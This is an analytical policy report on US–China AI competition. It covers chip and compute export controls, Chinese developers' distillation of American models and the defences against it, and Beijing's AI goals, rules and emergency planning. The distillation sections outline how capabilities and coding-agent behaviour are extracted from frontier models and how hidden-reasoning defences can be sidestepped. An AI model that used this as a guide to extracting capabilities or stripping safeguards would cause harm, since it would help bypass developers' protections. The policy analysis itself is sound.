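In late November Reuters reported that two leading Chinese developers were running late or expected to be. The story, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to grow to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute. In that case Kimi K4, due in January on the usual schedule, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

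The new rule had been in force for only a week, and existing suppliers have until February to get licences, so it would be a mistake to count these delays as its results. One of the sources attributed Zhipu's delay so far partly to better American safeguards against distillation, and only predicted that the rule would push the release into 2027. Moonshot's figure assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen because the US will consider licence applications case by case.

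Companies' actions so far are better evidence. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and it is looking for capacity in Europe, where the same limit on serving Chinese companies applies. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare compute.

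US curbs on overseas computing will affect Chinese companies differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to adapt to its chips.

### Whether a wider lead reduces the risk

Supporters of controls want, first of all, to widen America's lead over China. Chip factories cannot meet demand, so a chip made for China usually means one fewer for American customers. The Institute for Progress argues that this was true of the H200 because it competes with leading American chips for wafers, memory or packaging. Each sale would therefore narrow the lead by giving China more computing power and leaving American customers with less.

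A wider lead matters for catastrophic risk mainly because it gives people time. American developers could test a dangerous model for longer without being overtaken, and defenders would have longer to prepare for open-weight models with the same hacking capabilities. Defenders get this time more or less automatically if Chinese models arrive later, but longer testing happens only if American companies choose it. If they use the extra months to build stronger models sooner, controls will have widened the lead without making those models any safer.

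Controls might also give the US something to trade in negotiations, but the record is mixed. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) noted that chip controls were absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less need for relief as its own industry grew. Yet Beijing protested loudly in November. The most likely explanation is that China can do without direct purchases, which Beijing was already discouraging, more easily than its developers can do without rented chips. If so, the US has more to offer on rented compute than on sales. But it has leverage only if it is willing to relax the rule in exchange for concessions, and many in Congress want stricter controls whatever China does.

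### Self-reliance and influence

The main argument against controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner, after which the US will have nothing left to withhold. Huawei's expansion is evidence of that push. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, and that DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

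The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei cannot come close to meeting Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever the US does. The H20 and H200 episodes strongly support the second point, since Beijing held its companies back from buying both times the US reopened sales. Critics can fairly answer that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, selling more chips now would not reverse that.

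The disagreement over export controls is largely about timing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the gap between Chinese and American models would widen in the near term, but that the Chinese industry could become less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. The near-term chip shortage matters more if the most dangerous AI systems arrive before 2030, while China's self-sufficiency matters more if they are 15 years away.

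Training models will test China's self-reliance more than running them, which is much less demanding. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, delaying the model's release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

Huang makes the related argument that selling chips to China preserves American influence by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His commercial interest in those sales does not make him wrong, but selling a chip gives the seller no say in how the buyer tests a model. A company that rents out computing power has more influence, because it can check who its customers are and cut them off. The new rule could lose that influence by driving Chinese developers to Huawei. The Commerce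 Department could instead keep some of it by granting licences on condition that customers meet safety requirements, though the rule contains no such requirements.

### Beijing's position and the talks

The Chinese government treats the controls as an attempt to hold back the country's development under the pretext of national security. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the rule broke with what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but also asked for a return to consultation. The same state-run newspaper cited Chinese experts who said the rule would not curb the country's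 progress in AI, though Moonshot's reported expectations suggest that it would.

Opponents of controls worry that such anger makes Beijing less willing to negotiate about safety. Concern about Beijing's reaction may already have affected enforcement. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing had been preparing for tougher curbs before the rule, and that the US–China trade truce expires in January.

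So far the rule has not stopped the two governments from talking. Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen in mid-November, and an Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December said they were expected to meet again in Miami later in the month. This is only weak evidence that controls do no harm, because the rule is less than three weeks old and China may still retaliate. A meeting is also little indication of how much either side will concede.

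### Testing a proposed control

An adviser assessing a new control should ask which input it limits, how soon it would work, how Chinese companies could get around it, and what would show that it had failed. The following are reasonable answers for the main controls now in force.

| Control on | Input limited | How soon | Ways round it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Finished chips in China | Months | Smuggling; graphics cards just under the limit; renting | Smuggled chips replace most of the lost sales |
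| Chipmaking tools | Chinese logic dies | Years | Several passes on older machines; larger or stacked dies | SMIC makes much denser chips in volume at a good yield |
| HBM | Finished Ascend chips | About two years, once stockpiles run out | Smuggling; slower memory | Ascend output keeps rising without foreign HBM |
| Remote access | Rented compute abroad | From February 2027 for existing suppliers | Front companies; separate data centres, each below the threshold | Large Chinese training runs continue abroad without licences |

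The signs of failure in the table concern chips and compute because the quality of Chinese models is ambiguous evidence of whether controls work. A strong model might be strong because of distillation or a clever design, and a late one might be late for reasons unrelated to chips, as GLM-5.5 partly was. It is best to check first whether the control reduced China's access to chips or compute, and only then whether models got worse or came later.

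Some ways around a control also matter more than others. A company could stay below the remote-access threshold by renting 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would be useful for small experiments and serving customers, but a large training run needs its chips to work together, and the rule counts linked data centres as one.

The bills now before the Senate would work at very different speeds. One would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools. It would have little effect on the models Chinese developers release in 2027, which will be trained on chips that already exist or soon will. Another would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. This could reduce smuggling within months but would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China.

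## Judging how much Chinese developers gain from American models

Despite a shortage of chips, Chinese developers stay close to the American frontier, partly through fast following, which means progressing with fewer resources by trailing a leader. A follower can train its models on the leader's outputs, reuse methods the leader has already shown to work, and buy training materials once they get cheaper. Most outsiders accept that Chinese developers do some of this, but they disagree about how many months it saves. The answer matters for predicting what would happen if American models became harder to copy.

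### How distillation works

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. To teach its model hard skills, it relies increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. This takes a lot of compute because many attempts fail. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

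Distillation lets a follower skip much of that search. The follower collects a stronger model's answers in the area it wants to improve and throws out the bad ones, for instance by running the code or checking the final number. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word, so that the model learns the steps as well as the conclusions. After that, it can do reinforcement learning from a much better starting point. The stronger model can also grade answers to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in this way.

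The gains can be large. Hindustan Times reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from the company's own most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the stronger American model runs on American infrastructure, which leaves Chinese developers' scarce chips free for other work. It also points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

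### Other ways of following

Simply knowing that something works saves a follower from exploring dead ends. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers soon built their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also cites AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little about it was public. Methods also spread through published papers, gossip among researchers and people changing jobs.

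Waiting makes training materials cheaper too. American developers pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings such as a simulated office program with automatic marking. Suppliers often sell the same materials more widely and for much less a few months later, according to ChinaTalk. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's weights.

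Epoch AI notes that these routes narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. Chinese developers publish a lot, so American companies learn from them too.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September totals for four of the seven.

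| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | More than 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Named again |

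The September report also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. Some of the increase since February may be due to better detection, and the totals cover periods of different lengths.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their summary does not accuse the government of ordering the campaigns, which would be a much more serious charge.

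China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that China would retaliate if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Alibaba did not respond when Global Times asked about an earlier accusation in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted a former SenseTime research head, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

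The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The American companies object to rivals doing it without permission, and Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that they treat it as a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic also alleges fraud, saying the networks that supplied the access used stolen cards and passwords.

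Anthropic has a commercial interest in both these accusations and export controls. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) ties the dispute to whether investors will think Anthropic's lead is defensible when it sells shares. The company also argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, but there is some evidence from other sources. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distil reasoning from leading models. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though they could have learned this from American models' answers posted on the web.

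The campaigns very probably happened, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what the Chinese companies gained. According to Infobae, Moonshot sent about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, so some of the traffic also served customers. Alibaba also used Claude to build its training systems and research new model designs, which helps a developer but is not distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the likely effect of the February campaigns "very mixed". A few well-chosen examples of a missing skill can help a lot, but much of the usage is routine data cleaning that many models could do.

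### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most widely cited estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers comes from the Institute for Progress. In ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with small models, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead, also about 6.5 months, is close to the gap that testers observe.

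A simple formula shows what the estimate depends on. If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and a developer's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows by a factor of g each year, then

lead in months = 12 × ln R / ln g.

With R = 16, a lead of 13 months requires g to be about 13. Halving the lead has the same effect as multiplying the follower's compute by four, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the value of distillation. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time, and the observed gap of seven months is subtracted from the resulting lead.

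| Compute ratio R | Yearly growth g | Lead from compute | Months left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| 8 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 16 | 60 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 5 | 21 | 14 |

The ratio of 16 is plausible for the leading companies but not for the two countries, although people often use it to compare countries. If China has 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated elsewhere, the US can have at most about six times as many. Comparing companies is better here because most of a country's chips never train a frontier model.

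The growth rate is much less certain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some common assumptions could move estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. If it fell 60-fold a year, compute would explain nearly the whole gap and distillation would hardly matter. That conclusion would be circular, though, because distillation is part of the reason that matching a model takes less compute over time.

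The 6.5-month estimate is the weakest step in the argument. DeepSeek trained its small models on the outputs of another of its own models, with access to that model's full reasoning. A large model that is already good should gain less from a foreign model whose reasoning is hidden. The estimate matches the observed gap, but this doesn't confirm it, because any other six-month advantage would produce the same match.

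Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would make distillation worth up to six months. In *2028*, Anthropic expects that closing the loopholes in both chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but Anthropic is an interested party and its figure combines two policies. The ChinaTalk analysis, which adds the other routes of fast following, tentatively puts the total at somewhat more than 6.5 months. Three to seven months is a reasonable range for distillation alone, and the evidence does not support anything more exact.

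### Whether the efficiency is home-grown

Some analysts give more credit to Chinese engineering. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that scarcity has made efficiency central to Chinese research. One example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to work with very short numbers from the start. China also has many skilled researchers, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay to work.

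To narrow the gap with American developers, Chinese developers would have to improve their methods faster. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect that, because companies with more compute can run more experiments. DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is weak evidence of superior efficiency. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, this figure leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

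ByteDance offers rare evidence of what a developer loses by not distilling other companies' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not do so, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He had little reason to invent this, although he may have been explaining away other problems. A start-up that made the same choice would probably fall further behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that developers distil mainly to make up for a lack of data, which is a bigger problem for independent companies than for internet giants.

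### Defences and their limits

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. They also use classifiers, programs that look for signs of bulk extraction, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on some types of account, and it charges for requests it refuses as suspected distillation. The American agencies recommend that companies also send suspected users' requests to weaker models without telling them, which could leave a wrongly suspected customer with worse answers and no explanation.

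Anthropic says the new measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Neither figure measures how much worse Chinese models will be as a result. Anthropic can only count extraction it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. But the measures may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, so it evidently takes the problem seriously. In late November, Tom's Hardware cited a report that hidden reasoning was already causing trouble for DeepSeek.

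Hiding a model's reasoning protects its coding skills less than its other skills. When a model works as a programming agent, it opens files, edits them and runs tests, often on the customer's computer, and the customer sees each action. An imitator can record these actions, keep the sessions in which the code passed its tests, and train a model on them. It can then improve that model with reinforcement learning, since a computer can check code automatically. Chinese developers seem to have concentrated on coding. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in the February disclosure were mostly about coding by agents, and Alibaba's much larger campaign also targeted software engineering. Coding skills also help a model automate AI research and attack computer systems.

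The bluntest defence against distillation is to withdraw access. On 12 June the US government briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that two days earlier, Anthropic had written to two senators accusing operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges. The timing alone does not show that the letter led to the suspension. A nationality rule is a poor way to stop distillation. Anthropic already refused to serve companies in China, and the distillers were using false identities, so the people most certain to lose access were honest customers in other countries.

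### Copied abilities and missing safeguards

Developers who distill a model train their own on its outputs. They want useful answers and have no reason to keep refusals, so their model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic both warn of this. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed in an April memo that distillation also lets foreign developers deliberately remove safeguards. But a Chinese developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests whether or not it has distilled, so it is still responsible if it fails to add safeguards.

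Safeguards on an American model may still keep some dangerous skills out of a model trained on its outputs. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing software exploits, against 76 percent for the leading American models, and did not refuse such work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, from which Anthropic's filters had removed advanced hacking. This fits the results, but Chinese models have trailed in hacking since at least early 2025, and the gap could have other causes.

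The evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable is also mixed. The American agencies say it did, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Infobae says Zhipu tried to distil Fable but gave up because the defences were too strong.

What American companies release also affects how fast Chinese developers can follow. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Part of the present gap therefore results from American release decisions. Zhang expects distillation at best to let ByteDance keep narrowing the gap, and doubts it could take the company past the frontier.

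## Reading what the Chinese government wants from AI

Access to chips and American models affects how fast Chinese developers can advance. Whether the West can safely slow down also depends on what the Chinese government wants those developers to build. If it is trying to reach AI that surpasses humans before the US does, a Western slowdown would give it a better chance of getting there first. If it mainly wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, a slowdown would matter much less. The public evidence mostly supports the second view, but much of it comes from official documents, some of which are far more informative than others.

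### How much weight to give each source

The table lists the main kinds of Chinese source, starting with the most authoritative. The Politburo is the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, and the State Council is the cabinet.

| Source | Example | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo statements and Xi Jinping's speeches | Study session on AI, April 2025 | What the leadership wants officials to work on |
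| State Council plans | "AI Plus", August 2025 | Where ministries and local governments will put their effort |
| Laws and binding rules | Measures on generative AI, 2023 | What companies must do now |
| Technical standards | Security standard for generative AI, 2025 | How regulators expect companies to comply |
| Remarks by ministry officials | Planning agency press conference, November 2026 | What one ministry is working on |
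| State media | Global Times editorials | How the Party wants people to see an issue |
| Scholars | Papers from Tsinghua or Fudan | Ideas that might become policy |

But for someone who wants to know what a company has to do today, a binding rule is better evidence than a speech by Xi.

It is useful to check whether a phrase Xi uses recurs in lower-level statements. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). He repeated the list in Shanghai in July 2026, in his *Keynote speech at the opening ceremony of the 2026 World AI Conference*, and it appears again in the conference chair's statement (CCTV News, 2026, *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）*). An adviser can therefore treat the list as settled policy. The chair's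 statement also asks the world's leading AI companies to be prudent in their research, but that request deserves less weight because it does not appear in Xi's speech.

Even the most authoritative plan is only a statement of intent. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, shows how people mistake intentions for achievements when they discuss data. Chinese developers start from much the same, mostly Western, internet as American developers, but foreign commentators often conclude that they have an advantage in training data because the Chinese government treats data as a strategic national asset. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Later in training, developers need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is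 at a very early stage compared with America's.

Official statistics need similar care. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026) repeats a Chinese figure of more than 80 percent AI adoption in major industries. Without a definition of adoption, the figure could include a factory that runs its production line with AI and one that has bought a few chatbot accounts. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports an official count of standards, which does not show how many companies use them.

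### Superintelligence or useful AI

The government's main AI plan, AI Plus, aims to spread the use of AI. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government, and global cooperation. These include robots, intelligent cars, teaching, medical diagnosis and city management. The plan's best-known targets are also for adoption. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AI that surpasses humans.

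Other officials describe the same priority. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, calls for an "application-oriented approach" in an article that Cowhig translated. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model". According to Asia Times (2026), he argued that AI will be adopted most deeply in manufacturing, where each extra percentage point of yield adds to profit. He also said that Chinese investors were putting their money into applications and industry, while Americans were betting on a few model companies.

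The scale of investment partly supports him. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at roughly 23 times China's. This comparison leaves out state money, which matters more in China. Caixin reported in October that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) had backed a batch of projects, and that the government had finished placing 800 billion yuan of policy finance in the digital economy, AI and other fields. Neither total shows how much went to frontier models.

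Several company leaders, however, openly want to go much further. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called general intelligence only a starting point and superintelligence the final aim. These statements attract investors and researchers, so they may overstate what the companies are doing. But both companies train large general-purpose models, which they would have little need for if they cared only about factory software.

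Some official language also makes AI sound like a race. Chen calls AI a new arena of strategic rivalry among major powers and wants China to mobilise resources nationwide for a leap in its capabilities. AI Plus itself includes automated research and development. Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from automating AI research, which a government could begin doing for ordinary economic reasons.

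The best evidence against a state-led race is that Beijing has twice held its companies back from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, depriving its own developers of computing power they badly needed. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would want every good chip it could get. Beijing may be preparing for a longer race in which self-reliance matters more, but that is different from trying to overtake the US before 2030.

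Most likely, the government's priority is to spread the use of AI, while some of China's leading companies pursue superintelligence. The government tolerates their pursuit and provides some of the money. The evidence doesn't rule out a secret state programme, but such a programme would need a great many chips in one place, and China has few to spare. The government could also shift its priority to superintelligence quickly, because the companies it would need already exist.

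### The rules in force

China has no general AI law. It regulates AI through a set of narrower rules, most of them written since 2022.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules (2022) | Yes | Services that could sway public opinion must file details of their recommendation algorithms with the CAC |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (August 2023) | Yes | Public services with such influence must register and pass a security assessment before release |
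| Labelling measures (September 2025) | Yes | AI-generated content must carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Yes | The state must support AI research, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and oversight |
| Security standard GB/T 45654 (April 2025) | No | Developers should test for 31 kinds of risk, by set criteria |
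| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | Developers and regulators should grade AI risks, including loss of control, and guard against them |

To pass the assessment under the Interim Measures, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, respects people's rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The security standard sets out tests for these aims. The standard is officially only recommended, but a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it.

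The framework goes furthest on catastrophic risk. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it with the country's computer emergency team. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its applications, and those to society as a whole. The risks it lists include help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, misuse of open-source models, and loss of human control. Version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control a principle of governance and calls for more agreement on how to address it jointly. It also proposes grading a system's risk by where people use it, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. Zhang and colleagues expect the framework to inform later regulation, but for now a developer can ignore it without breaking any law.

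The binding rules mostly control content, as the enforcement cases in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* illustrate. Police in Jiangsu detained a man for using AI to invent a story that two officials had been punished. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison for an app that produced obscene material, and they have appealed. Neither case concerns whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

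A model could therefore pass every political test and still be dangerous. The Interim Measures also apply only to services for the public, so a developer could lose control of a model it was still training, or using only for its own research, before having to register anything. However, regulators already know who runs the main public models and can demand tests before release, so they could add tests for dangerous abilities without creating a new system. Western critics overlook this when they dismiss the Chinese system as mere censorship.

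New legislation is coming slowly. In May the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but The National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 draft laws that the council planned to submit this year, and none is an AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, repeated the promise to speed up work on a basic AI law, Caixin reported. He also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. In late 2025 the CAC had published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities. Officials often speak of "healthy development" when discussing the general law, so it may promote the industry as much as restrain it.

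### Planning for AI emergencies

The government has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan put AI security on a list with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
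4. recovery and reconstruction

In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that apply this scheme to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and hidden backdoors in models, into ten types and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Zhang and colleagues read AI's inclusion on the national list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which they define as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, because the same list includes network data security, and "AI security" in Chinese policy often refers to harmful content or leaked data. The framework's reference to loss of control is better evidence.

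They propose adding frontier safety policies, which leading AI companies elsewhere already use, to the first two phases. In the prevention phase, a developer would announce which dangerous abilities it will test for, what results would cross a threshold, and what it will do if a model crosses one. In the monitoring phase, it would run the tests at set intervals so that it could notice a rising score before anyone was hurt. For example, if the threshold were the ability to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, a model that came close would trigger tighter security and more testing, and one that crossed it might never be released. A voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, already has "yellow lines" and "red lines" that work this way.

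The proposal, from researchers at Tsinghua, Fudan and other universities, would make such policies compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risk. The government has not adopted it. California already requires large developers to publish and follow similar policies, so Chinese companies would not face a burden that their American rivals avoid. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a developer that writes its own thresholds can set them too high, and no Chinese body yet has both the skill and the authority to correct it.

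### China's international programme

China presents itself abroad as the country that will share AI with everyone else. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 combines technical supervision with help for industry and international cooperation, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same month.

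A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Asia Times reports 28 partners, probably because it leaves out China. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is legally independent of the United Nations, though its agreement follows the principles of the UN Charter.

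The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The planning agency and other departments published an action plan covering areas such as data, computing power, talent, standards and ethics, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). These are mostly offers of technology and training. They could win China customers and support for its technical standards, but they don't limit what a frontier developer may build.

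China says that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for compulsory testing of frontier models and asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders who endorsed the call, including the leader of Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO. China did not sign, and neither did the US, Britain or France. This alone is weak evidence of China's position, since the call remains open and China may object to joining a text it did not help write. But it suggests that China's general support for the UN may not extend to a UN body with power to check Chinese models.

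### Slowing down and the charge of containment

China's reaction to Amodei's call for pacing was hostile. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China.

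Guo's reported words, which people often cite as proof that Beijing rejects any slowdown, did not mention the speed of development. Amodei had also wanted the US to keep restricting chips and to hold as large a lead as possible while it slowed. A Chinese official could reject that proposal without having any view on whether frontier AI is moving too fast. No Western government has yet offered China a slowdown without the restrictions, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

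The complaint about containment is consistent at every level. Xi said in July that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The World Internet Conference report, which Chinese and foreign experts wrote together, describes export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. The Fudan scholars object to the American habit of presenting talks as something US leadership makes possible. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like in practice while the US restricts China's access to frontier compute.

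The charge of containment is partly true. American supporters of export controls openly want to keep China behind, and several of them give safety as the reason. That does not make the controls unjustified, but it gives Beijing grounds for suspicion when the same people ask it to slow down.

### Sincere and strategic readings

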